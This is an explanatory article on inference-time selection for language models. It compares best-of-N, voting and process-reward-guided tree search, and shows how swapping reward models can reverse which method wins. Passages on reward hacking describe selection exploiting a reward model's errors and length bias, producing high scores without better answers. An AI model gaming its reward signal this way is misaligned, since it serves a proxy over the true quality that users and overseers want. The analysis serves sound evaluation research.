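# Testing whether an inference-time selection method still wins under a different reward model

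## What a reward model does in selection, and what changing it can show

Inference-time selection improves a generative model's output without retraining the model. A language model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different answers, some better than others. A selection method samples several answers and returns one. Selection can also be used with image generators and translation systems.

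Most selection methods choose among outputs using a second model trained to score them. If a study tests a new method with only one scoring model, its result applies to that pair. The method may be better in general, or it may only suit that scorer. Repeating the comparison with a different scorer is a way to check, but what this can show depends on the scorer's role in the study.

### From a pool of candidates to one output

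The *policy model* samples N answers to a prompt, and these form the *candidate pool*. A *verifier* is anything that scores or checks candidates, such as a program that runs unit tests, a language model with a grading prompt, or a *reward model*, which is a learned model that gives an output a score meant to reflect its quality. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) sorts verifiers by what they score. An *outcome reward model* scores the whole answer. A *process reward model* scores each reasoning step, so someone has to choose how to combine the step scores, for example by taking the lowest or the product, before the model can rank finished answers. But it can also score unfinished answers, which lets a search drop bad lines of reasoning early.

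Three simple selection rules serve as baselines almost everywhere. *Best-of-N* returns the candidate with the highest reward-model score. *Majority voting* returns the most frequent final answer and needs no reward model, though it only works where answers can match exactly, as in arithmetic. *Weighted voting* adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest sum. Here is an invented pool of six solutions to one arithmetic problem, with scores from two invented reward models:

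| Final answer | Scores from reward model A | Scores from reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 45 (three candidates) | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| 50 (two candidates) | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3 |
| 12 (one candidate) | 0.9 | 0.2 |

With reward model A, majority voting returns 45, weighted voting returns 50 (the scores for 50 sum to 1.1, against 0.9 and 0.8 for the other two answers), and best-of-6 returns 12. With reward model B, all three rules return 45. If 45 is correct, majority voting beats best-of-6 under A and ties with it under B, although neither rule has changed.

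The rules also differ in how much of the reward model they use. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, as *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves its choice unchanged. Weighted voting also uses the size of the scores, so two reward models that rank every pool identically can give different results. For example, squaring all of A's scores changes the weighted vote's answer from 50 to 12.

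*True reward* is the quality the study cares about, such as correctness or human judgment, which the reward model only approximates. A perfect selector would pick by true reward, and its result on the same pool of candidates is the *oracle ceiling*. When the measure is correctness, this ceiling is also called pass@N, the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula as one minus the Nth power of the probability of failure. For example, a policy model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@16 of about 81%. A selector can therefore raise accuracy on that problem from 10% to at most about 81%, whichever reward model it uses.

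A larger pool can contain a better best candidate, but it also creates more chances for the reward model to misjudge one. *Reward hacking* means that selection finds outputs with high reward-model scores while their true reward stagnates or falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item. Similarly, the top-scoring candidate among hundreds is often one that the reward model overrated. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per problem from a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512.

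### Selecting, grading and supplying parts

A reward model can play three roles in a study, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The reward model's first role is to select the output. In a typical case, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) samples 16 reasoning traces per prompt, ranks them by a learned reward and compares the top one with a random pick from the same traces. It also runs majority voting and weighted voting on shared candidates, and finds weighted voting strongest at the larger pool sizes. The cleanest form of *reward-model swap* changes the reward model in this role while keeping the candidate pools and the grading fixed. It tests whether a method's lead depends on how good the selector is and what kinds of mistakes it makes.

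Because human ratings are expensive, many studies also use a second reward model to grade the selected answers, treating its score as the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established this approach. It treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, used it to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. The smaller models then selected answers, which the gold model graded. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) writes this as a formula with two reward models, one that ranks the candidates and one that evaluates the winner.

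Changing only the reward model that grades the outputs leaves the selected outputs the same, so it tests whether the improvement shows up on more than one measure of quality. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) runs this test on its method for choosing which pairs of answers people should label. Reward models trained on the labeled pairs pick one of eight responses, and two public reward models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, grade the picks. The new method beats all five baselines under both graders. This is decent evidence that the gain is not specific to one grader, though both graders are learned reward models and could share errors that a human rater would catch.

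Using the same reward model to select and grade answers causes problems. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) grades each returned answer by its rank within the prompt's own pool, according to the reward model that selected it. Best-of-N therefore scores N/(N+1) with any reward model that produces no ties. A best-of-16 winner gets 16/17, or about 0.94, even if the reward model assigns scores at random. This grade can measure how much reward a given number of samples yields, but it cannot show that the answers got better. Switching to a different reward model for both selection and grading would not fix this.

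Part of this problem has a statistical fix. A prompted language model often gives the same answer different scores on different calls, so selection favors answers that happened to score high. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that reusing the selection scores to evaluate the winner can overstate its expected score, and that the highest observed score can rise with N even when all candidates are equally good. With three scores per candidate, its estimator selects on two and grades on the third, repeats this with each score held out in turn, and averages the results. For independent scores, the paper proves that this removes the bias exactly, and that an unbiased estimate from such a table of scores is possible only if at least one score per candidate stays out of the selection. The fix removes only noise, so a judge that systematically overrates long answers will overrate them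 again on the held-out call.

In its third role, the reward model supplies parts of the selection method itself. Yu and colleagues train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. Where the network's error is large, the answer is probably unlike anything the reward model can judge, so the method subtracts a penalty proportional to that error from the answer's score. When they used activations from a randomly initialized network instead, peak accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.1% to 78.1% at the best penalty strength, so the reward model's activations do matter. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) uses the shape of the score distribution instead. It fits a normal curve to the highest scores and uses it to predict the best score in a larger sample.

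Swapping the reward model in this role means rebuilding the method, which involves retraining the penalty network, refitting the curve and deciding whether to retune the settings. The swap therefore tests the procedure for building the method, and a failure could come from the new reward model's scores, its internals, or a setting that suited the old one. Best-of-N has fewer ways to fail, so a comparison between the two is somewhat unfair unless both are set up with the same care.

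### The advantage, and three ways it can survive

Write S(method, r) for the average true reward that a method achieves with reward model r. The *advantage* of the method over a baseline is

D(r) = S(method, r) − S(baseline, r),

with the same policy model, task and budget on both sides. The dependence of the advantage on the reward model is D(r₁) − D(r₂). If the baseline is majority voting, its score is the same under both reward models and cancels, so the dependence is just the change in the method's own score. If the baseline is best-of-N, both terms move. A method can then lose its advantage without getting any worse, because a better reward model has lifted best-of-N.

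S has to be in the same units under both reward models, so it can't be a raw reward-model score, since each model has its own scale. Using correctness as the measure avoids this problem. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* avoids it by expressing each improvement relative to the baseline's gain over a random pick from the same pool.

The strength of the test also depends on the choice of r₂. The *lineage* of a reward model or policy model is the base model and training data it was built from. Two reward models with the same base and overlapping data will probably make many of the same mistakes, and if they do, swapping one for the other is a much weaker test than it appears.

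Saying that an advantage "survives" a change of reward model can mean any of three things. The weakest is that D(r₁) and D(r₂) have the same sign. A stronger claim is that both are positive by more than sampling error. The strongest is that they are similar in size, which is a claim about the difference D(r₁) − D(r₂) and needs its own error estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method leads by 3 points with the first reward model, give or take 1.5, and by 1 point with the second, give or take 2. The sign is the same, but the second lead could easily be chance, so the advantage does not meet the second standard. These results also don't show that the advantage depends on the reward model. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the leads is 2 points, give or take 2.5, a range that includes zero. A single swap on a few hundred prompts will often provide too little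 data to establish either survival or dependence.

### Why the winner can change

A short calculation shows how a swap can reverse a ranking even when both reward models are useful and neither is hacked. Take the candidates for one prompt. Their true reward has standard deviation σ, and the reward-model score has correlation ρ with it. Assume that score and true reward are jointly Gaussian. Then a candidate whose score lies z standard deviations above the pool's mean has, on average, a true reward ρσz above the mean. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score. The highest of N independent standard normal draws has an expected value M_N, so the expected gain in true reward over a random pick is

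ρ · σ · M_N.

Yu and colleagues use the same step in their analysis of best-of-N and give √(2 log N) as an upper bound for M_N. The bound is loose at small N. For N = 16, it gives 2.35, while M₁₆ is about 1.77.

Now compare best-of-16 with a baseline that needs no reward model and gains 0.9σ over a random pick. Again the numbers are invented.

| Correlation ρ | Gain of best-of-16 | Gain of baseline | Advantage of best-of-16 |
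|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.71σ | 0.9σ | −0.19σ |
| 0.51 | 0.90σ | 0.9σ | about 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.24σ | 0.9σ | +0.34σ |

A study with the first reward model correctly reports that the baseline wins, and a study with the third correctly reports the opposite. Changing the reward model from 0.4 to 0.7 shifts the result by 0.53σ, which is larger than either advantage. Researchers have also found real reversals, for instance between tree search and best-of-N when they changed the process reward model.

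The break-even point moves with the budget. M₆₄ is about 2.34, so with 64 candidates even the reward model with ρ = 0.4 gains 0.94σ and edges past a baseline that stays at 0.9σ. (Majority voting would itself change with a larger pool, so the crossing point would be somewhere else.)

Some comparisons cannot reverse in this model. With the same reward model, best-of-16 beats best-of-8 by 0.34ρσ, since M₈ is about 1.42. This advantage is positive for every positive ρ, but it shrinks from 0.24σ to 0.14σ as ρ falls from 0.7 to 0.4. In general, a reversal requires two methods that depend on the reward model to different degrees, and two reward models on opposite sides of the crossing point. This is why a comparison with majority voting can depend so heavily on the choice of reward model.

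By the same algebra, a study that grades by the selecting reward model's raw scores can report a bigger improvement for a worse reward model. Suppose the score equals true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, the case for which Gao and colleagues derive the expected true reward at a given score. The score then has standard deviation σ/ρ, and the winner's score is on average M_N·σ/ρ above the mean. With N = 16 and ρ = 0.7, selection raises the score by 2.5σ and true reward by 1.24σ. With ρ = 0.4, it raises the score by 4.4σ but true reward by only 0.71σ.

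### Which correlation, and how well the formula fits

The ρ in the formula is the correlation among candidates for the same prompt. People usually compute the correlation over all prompts pooled together, so it is easy to use the wrong figure. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across the whole data set but only 0.27 within prompts. Most of the agreement was about which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Adding deliberately bad responses raised the pooled correlation to 0.82 without making the judge any better at separating similar responses.

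Landesberg's data also allow a rough check of the formula. A perfect selector has ρ = 1 and gains σ·M_N, so the Gaussian model predicts that a reward model captures a share ρ of the possible gain over random choice, whatever the pool size. Landesberg measured this share, called recovery, for five language-model judges on about 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation within prompts | Share of oracle gain |
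|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The model fits surprisingly well for one so crude, with every judge within about six percentage points of the prediction. It fits less well when GPT-5 compared responses in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. GPT-5 then recovered 51.3% with a within-prompt correlation of only 0.36, although Landesberg treats that result as exploratory because many of the comparisons were missing. These results are all for pools of four, where the extreme top of the score distribution hardly matters.

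Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) support the Gaussian picture under heavier selection in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on preferences from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which also served as the grader. A formula derived from choosing among independent Gaussian draws with noisy comparisons explained 97 to 99% of the variation in results. But the grader is itself a reward model, and the errors one learned model makes in imitating another may be more regular than its errors about human judgment or correctness.

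### What happens in the tail

With Gaussian errors and a positive ρ, more candidates always help. Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall as selection got stronger, and concluded that either the noise was not of the assumed kind or something other than noise was involved. Selection is most vulnerable to errors at the extreme top of the scores. At N = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of the score distribution, which barely affects a correlation computed over all candidates.

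Gui and colleagues analyze how different kinds of reward-model error affect best-of-N. A very high score can come from a very good answer or a very large error. If errors are Gaussian, huge ones are so rare that a good answer becomes the more likely explanation, and best-of-N keeps improving as N grows. With Laplace errors, which have fatter tails, the gain levels off. With even heavier tails, a huge error is always a plausible explanation, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and the expected result falls back to that of a random pick. Results can be worse still when some answers are scored less reliably than others. If bad answers get the noisiest scores, they fill the top of the ranking, and best-of-N can do worse than random choice even though each error is Gaussian. In one simulation of this kind, selection failed with a reward model that still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

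They tested how often this happens in practice, using 13 reward models on five tasks with pools of 32 answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers with the top eighth of scores were at least as good as the average. The six exceptions all came from one task, writing short Python programs. There, best-of-32 with the reward model Starling-7B was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a single random answer, and with the much larger Nemotron-340B it was correct 7.6 points less often. The other seven reward models showed no such defect on that task. Changing the reward model can therefore change whether best-of-N beats plain sampling on that task, which the Gaussian formula rules out for any positive ρ. Larger pools could still reveal defects in the other 59 combinations, since a defect confined to the top thousandth of scores is very hard to detect with 32 candidates.

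## Tree search against best-of-N under seven process reward models

Best-of-N uses the reward model once, on finished answers, while tree search uses it after every step to decide which unfinished solutions the policy model should continue. Whether this extra guidance helps depends heavily on the reward model, but the early comparisons each relied on only one reward model.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested one policy model, Google's PaLM 2-S*, on 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. They first trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a public set of human labels for solution steps written by GPT-4, and found that even best-of-N exploited it easily. They then trained another on PaLM 2's own solutions and used it for their search experiments. Tree search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets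 but often fell behind as the budget grew toward 256 samples. On easy problems, more search made results worse. On moderately hard problems, tree search kept winning, and on the hardest, no method helped much. Choosing the method by difficulty and budget nearly beat best-of-N with a quarter of the samples.

Hugging Face's 2024 blog post *Scaling test-time compute with open models* repeated the exercise with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and, again, one process reward model. Beam search, the simplest kind of tree search, needed 4 samples to match best-of-16 and 16 samples to match best-of-256. Neither study could separate the effect of the search method from that of the reward model.

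Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, criticized this reliance on single reward models and repeated the comparison with seven. (Like Snell and colleagues, they use the name best-of-N for any procedure that samples N complete answers and scores them at the end, even if the final choice is by weighted voting.)

### How beam search and diverse verifier tree search work

Beam search has two settings, the number of samples N and the number of continuations M for each surviving partial solution. With N = 16 and M = 4, it works like this:

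1. The policy model writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best N/M = 4.
3. The policy model writes 4 continuations of each survivor, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
4. Scoring, cutting and continuing repeat until the solutions end, and a selection rule then picks one of the final answers.

Best-of-16 writes a similar number of steps but carries all 16 solutions to the end.

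Hugging Face's researchers found that when one step got a very high score, the search tended to keep only continuations of that step. In the example, this can happen at the second cut. If the four best continuations all have the same parent, every later solution shares one first step. The researchers developed *diverse verifier tree search* in response, which splits the search into N/M separate subtrees. With the same settings, there are four subtrees, and the search keeps the best of four candidates in each. An overrated step can then dominate only one subtree, but a subtree also survives when all four of its first steps are bad. Hugging Face found beam search better at small N and the diverse version better at large N. At N = M there is only one subtree, so the two methods are the same.

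### Why errors cost more when the scorer prunes

As a made-up example, suppose a policy model gets each step right 80% of the time on ten-step problems where one wrong step ruins the solution. A single sample is then correct 11% of the time, and four samples include at least one correct solution 37% of the time. So best-of-4 can't exceed 37% accuracy, however good its scorer is.

Suppose the same policy model writes four versions of each step and a reward model keeps one. If the kept step is right 98% of the time, the search solves 82% of the problems, far above the ceiling for best-of-4. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 85% it solves 20%. A reward model that is right 85% of the time is still better than picking steps at random, but the search would lose to best-of-4 if best-of-4 selected a correct solution from just over half of the pools that contain one. A modest drop in the quality of step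 scores can therefore change which method wins.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, work out this mechanism formally. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. A search that keeps one partial solution fails as soon as a single non-viable candidate outscores all the viable ones. With more non-viable candidates, it becomes more likely that one of them gets a large error in its favor, which is the winner's curse again, now at every step. If the chance of failure at step t is at least δ_t, the chance of still being on a viable path after T steps is at most

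(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) ⋯ (1 − δ_T).

Keeping w partial solutions helps because the search then loses its last viable path only if at least w non-viable candidates outscore every viable one, but this risk still compounds with depth. The argument is weaker for policy models that notice and correct their own mistakes, since a wrong step no longer ruins the solution.

Tree search may also make its earliest cuts using the least reliable scores. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured how well the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, predicted whether the final answer would be correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

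With tree search, you also can't swap reward models while keeping the candidate pool fixed, which would be the cleanest comparison. The reward model determines which solutions the policy model finishes, so changing it changes the pool and even the oracle ceiling. Search can therefore beat a perfect selector on best-of-N's pool, but a bad reward model can leave search with no correct answer to select.

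### The reversal

Liu and colleagues compared best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 samples, with M = 4. They tested on MATH-500, the same 500 problems Snell and colleagues used, and on AIME24, the 30 problems from a harder 2024 competition. The policy models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table lists the lineage of each of the seven reward models and the method that did better with it on MATH-500.

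| Process reward model | Base model | Source of the training solutions | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B tuned on math | Mostly best-of-N |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B tuned on math | Mostly best-of-N |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Mostly best-of-N |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-2 tuned on math, Qwen2-Math | Search, with the Llama policy |
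| Skywork-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Llama-2 tuned on math, Qwen2-Math | Search |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2-Math, Qwen2.5-Math | Search |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | Qwen2-Math, Qwen2.5-Math | Search |

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy model, search improved strongly with larger budgets under the Skywork and Qwen scorers. Under Math-Shepherd and the two RLHFlow scorers, it remained poor and even fell below majority voting. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy model, search also did poorly under the smallest Skywork scorer. Researchers would have recommended best-of-N if they had tested only with Math-Shepherd, but search if they had tested only with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

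All four reward models that favor search descend from Qwen2.5-Math, and the other three descend from Mistral or Llama. The result is therefore closer to a comparison of two lineages than to seven independent tests, though the split between the two Skywork models suggests that size matters too.

According to Liu and colleagues, the reversal happens because a reward model scores the policy model's solutions inaccurately when they differ from those it was trained on, and scoring every step makes this worse.

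This explanation only partly fits the reward models' origins. Qwen's reward models learned from solutions by Qwen models, yet they guided the Llama policy model well. The RLHFlow reward models share a base model with the Llama policy, but search with them performed poorly. A reward model's general quality seems to explain more. Liu and colleagues also found that results rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a reward model's measured ability to judge individual steps, although so few reward models provide only weak evidence for the shape of that relationship.

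### Which side of the comparison moves

In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report figures that help show whether the results of search or best-of-N change more when the reward model changes. They trained several process reward models on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base with different kinds of labels, and used them to guide a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy model on MATH-500. A single sample from the policy model was correct 65.8% of the time.

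| Reward model | Beam search | Best-of-N | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 59.8 | 76.0 | −16.2 |
| Conditional reward model, with added answer labels | 68.2 | 78.6 | −10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (different base) | 74.0 | 79.9 | −5.9 |
| Step labels plus answer labels | 75.4 | 78.8 | −3.4 |
| Answer labels only | 75.2 | 77.9 | −2.7 |
| Step labels plus the model's own guesses | 64.4 | 65.8 | −1.4 |
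| Reasoning state propagation (the new method) | 78.6 | 78.3 | +0.3 |

The two columns use different budgets. Beam search chose among 32 continuations at each step, while the best-of-N figures average over pools of 8 to 128 answers. The size of any single difference between the columns therefore means little, but the mismatch is the same in every row, so the rows can still be compared. Most of the variation between rows comes from beam search. Excluding the reward model trained partly on its own guesses, which did badly under both methods, best-of-N stayed between 76.0% and 79.9%, while beam search ranged from 59.8% to 78.6%. With the first reward model, beam search did worse than a single sample, although best-of-N gained ten points with the same model.

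The reward models also rank differently under the two methods. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was the best of the seven in best-of-N but only fourth in beam search, so best-of-N rankings are a poor guide to how reward models will do in search. In a separate test, Gan and colleagues trained their own method without answer labels, which lowered its score by 12.5 points in beam search and 2.4 points in best-of-N.

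Cinquin and colleagues found no advantage for search when they paired Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the scorers with which search won for Liu and colleagues, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The reward model was built from that policy model, so unfamiliarity with the policy's outputs should have been least of a problem here. Across 23 sets of math problems, best-of-8 averaged 72.7% and the best version of beam search averaged 71.9% while using far more tokens. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.19), so this is a tie and not a second reversal. One likely reason is the choice of problems. The reward model's training covered MATH, and its scores tracked correctness better there and on GSM8K than on the other sets. The larger budgets and less specialized policy models in Liu and colleagues' study may also have favored search. Search's advantage with Qwen's reward model therefore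 does not hold across policy models and problem sets.

### A stronger policy model favors best-of-N

Liu and colleagues also tested seven Qwen2.5 policy models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Search beat best-of-N for the small models but lost to it for the large ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models reason well enough not to need a check at each step.

In the invented ten-step example, if the policy model gets each step right 97% of the time instead of 80%, one sample is correct 74% of the time and a pool of four contains a correct solution 99.5% of the time. The pool then places almost no limit on best-of-4's accuracy. A search whose kept steps are right 98% of the time still solves 82%, so it now adds little. This also fits Hugging Face's large gains from beam search, which came from a policy model with only 1 billion parameters.

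Problem difficulty should work similarly, since a hard problem is one that the policy model rarely solves in a single attempt. Snell and colleagues sorted problems into five equal groups by the policy model's success rate. Liu and colleagues objected that this hides differences between policy models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solves more than three quarters of MATH-500 at least 80% of the time, so most of its five groups would be easy. They used fixed thresholds instead, calling a problem easy if the policy model solves it in at least half of its attempts and hard if it solves it in fewer than a tenth.

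For policy models below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, much as Snell and colleagues had found. Between 7 and 32 billion, diverse verifier tree search did well on easy and medium problems and beam search on hard ones. At 72 billion, best-of-N was best at every level. This last result doesn't fit the simple account, by which search should still do better on problems the large model usually fails, but MATH-500 may have too few of those problems to test this.

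### Turning step scores into one score

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to score a whole solution: by its lowest step score, its last one or the average. They combined each with two selection rules, returning the top-scoring solution or weighted voting. On MATH-500, two reward models reacted very differently:

| Step scores combined by | Final selection | Skywork-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
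|---|---|---|---|
| (not used) | Majority voting | 86.8 | 87.6 |
| Lowest | Top score | 83.0 | 87.4 |
| Lowest | Weighted voting | 86.6 | 87.6 |
| Last | Top score | 84.4 | 87.6 |
| Last | Weighted voting | 87.0 | 87.6 |
| Average | Top score | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| Average | Weighted voting | 86.8 | 87.6 |

With Skywork's scorer, results range from 83.0% to 87.0%, a difference of 20 problems. With Qwen's, they range from 87.4% to 87.8%, a difference of two problems. Qwen's reward model leads by 4.4 points when the method chooses the answer whose lowest step score is highest, but by only 0.6 points when it uses voting weighted by the last step's score.

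Liu and colleagues credit the steadiness of Qwen's reward model to its training data. The model's developers used a language model to remove wrong steps that had been labeled correct, which should make high scores more trustworthy. This explanation is plausible, but the two reward models differ in other ways.

Neither reward model improved the final choice much, since the best rule beat majority voting by only one problem in each column. Majority voting uses no reward model, yet its score differs by 0.8 points between the columns, so the candidate pools must have differed. Perhaps each reward model had already guided the search that produced its pool. If so, the table understates the reward models' contribution, because much of it would come before the final vote.

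Other studies disagree about the best way to combine step scores. Snell and colleagues and Hugging Face both preferred the last score. For Skywork's scorer, the average did better than the last score when selecting the top-scoring solution. Cinquin and colleagues found no significant difference between the last, lowest, average and product, which all gave about 72%, while the sum gave 67.6% and the maximum 68.8%. A sum can reward a solution for having more steps, and a maximum ignores every step but one. So some rules are bad in general, but the ranking of the reasonable ones depends on the reward model. Keeping the old rule when swapping reward models may therefore put the new model at a disadvantage.

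### Length bias

The two RLHFlow scorers have the same base model and size but differ in the source of their training data. With the same policy model and budget, search guided by the DeepSeek version produced nearly twice as many tokens as search guided by the Mistral version.

Liu and colleagues trace this to the training data. The DeepSeek solutions average 333 tokens, with 58 per step, and the Mistral solutions average 237, with 47 per step. A reward model trained mostly on longer solutions may score longer steps higher, and search then amplifies this bias by keeping those steps each time it prunes. This is a reasonable guess based on a comparison of two reward models. Confirming it would require training reward models on data that differ only in length.

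In one example of the effect, the problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 written only with the digits 0 and 2. Search with the Mistral version stopped after 890 tokens at 660, which contains no 2s. Search with the DeepSeek version produced 2,419 tokens of trial and error and reached the correct answer, 2220. In another example, two solutions to a problem about bags of coins both ended with the correct answer, 203. The reward model gave the last step 0.68 when it was 31 tokens long and 0.12 when it was 283 tokens long.

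Some scoring errors were unrelated to length. On a problem about a right triangle with sin D = 0.7, one solution divided by the wrong side and got 10 for a length that is about 7.1. The reward model scored that final step 0.99. Liu and colleagues found such failures on MATH problems and on the less familiar AIME problems.

Length bias also weakens the comparisons at equal N, because N is the number of samples, and a reward model that favors long steps makes each sample use more compute. If search improves after the reward model is swapped, part of the improvement may come from generating more tokens.

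### The 1B model against the 405B model

The study's title refers to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored 72.2% on MATH-500 with test-time search, compared with 71.4% for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The small model needed N = 512 to reach that score, twice the largest budget in the main experiments, where it reached 66.2%. The large model answered each problem once. On AIME24, the small model scored 10.0% and the large model scored 23.3%.

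The 0.8-point lead on MATH-500 amounts to four problems. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Grading also differed slightly, because Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to extract the 1B model's answers after some of its outputs lacked the marked final answer that the grading script looks for.

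The headline figures are reported without the name of a reward model, but another table strongly suggests that they used the 72B process reward model. In that table, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.0% on MATH-500 with a 7B process reward model and 91.0% with the 72B one. The summary of best strategies also lists 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the other rows of that summary, including the one for the 1B model, probably used the 72B scorer too. If so, the winner was a 1B model combined with a 72B model specialized in mathematics, rather than a 1B model alone.

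The compute comparison omits the reward model. Liu and colleagues give 3.07 × 10¹⁷ operations for inference with the 3B Llama model and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the 405B model. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, the first figure corresponds to about 100,000 tokens per MATH-500 problem, or 400 tokens for each of 256 samples. That is a normal length for these solutions, so generating them with the policy model accounts for the whole figure.

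By the same estimate, a 72B reward model that reads every token once uses 24 times as much compute as the 3B model that generated them. This brings the total to about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, 18 times as many as the 405B model uses. With a 7B reward model, the total would be 2.4 times the 405B model's. The difference in waiting time would be smaller, because scoring can process many tokens in parallel. The claimed hundredfold to thousandfold reduction in total compute also leaves out the compute used to train the reward model.

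Liu and colleagues may also have chosen their best strategy using the same problems on which they report its accuracy. Snell and colleagues avoided this by picking the best strategy for each difficulty level on one half of the test problems, measuring it on the other half, and then switching the halves. Liu and colleagues describe no such separation, and their definition of the best strategy refers to the correct answers. If they did choose the best configuration after seeing its results on the same problems, the reported accuracy is too high for the same reason that a best-of-N winner's score is. Suppose ten configurations all have a true accuracy of 70%. Each measurement on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so the highest of ten independent measurements would be about 3 points too high on average. Real configurations are tested on the same problems, so the inflation should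 be smaller, but it could still account for much of a 0.8-point lead. The paper also reports two different figures for the 3B model's best-strategy accuracy on MATH-500, 75.6% in one table and 78.2% in another.

AIME24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so its results can't settle much. The 3B model solves nine problems there and the 405B model solves seven (30.0% against 23.3%). For a paired test on single runs to reach the usual 5% level, the models must differ on at least six problems, all in the same direction, which is a gap of 20 points. The 1B model's deficit of four problems is also too small to reach that level.

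The gains over majority voting are much more solid. On MATH-500, the best strategy raised the 1B model from 39.0% to 66.2% and the 8B Llama model from 66.4% to 80.6%. Choosing the best strategy after seeing the results can't plausibly explain gains of 27 and 14 points. A strong reward model can get far more out of a weak policy model than voting can. How much of the gain would remain with a reward model no larger than the policy model is a separate question. Liu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as strong models supervising weak ones.

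### Reasoning models

The policy models in the main comparison write fairly short solutions. Reasoning models, which learn to produce long chains of thought with checks and corrections, could behave differently. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, 2025) tested eight models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, six of them reasoning models, on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. No strategy was best in every case. Beam search's accuracy stayed flat or fell as the beam grew, and for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B it dropped sharply beyond a beam size of two.

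This looks like strong evidence against search, but Agarwal and colleagues used no reward model. Their beam search keeps the partial solutions that the policy model itself considers most probable. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, show how much this matters. They ran beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects with three ordinary instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first scoring steps by the model's own confidence and then with Math-Shepherd. These are the changes from a single sample to a beam of four, in percentage points:

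| Policy model | Own confidence | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
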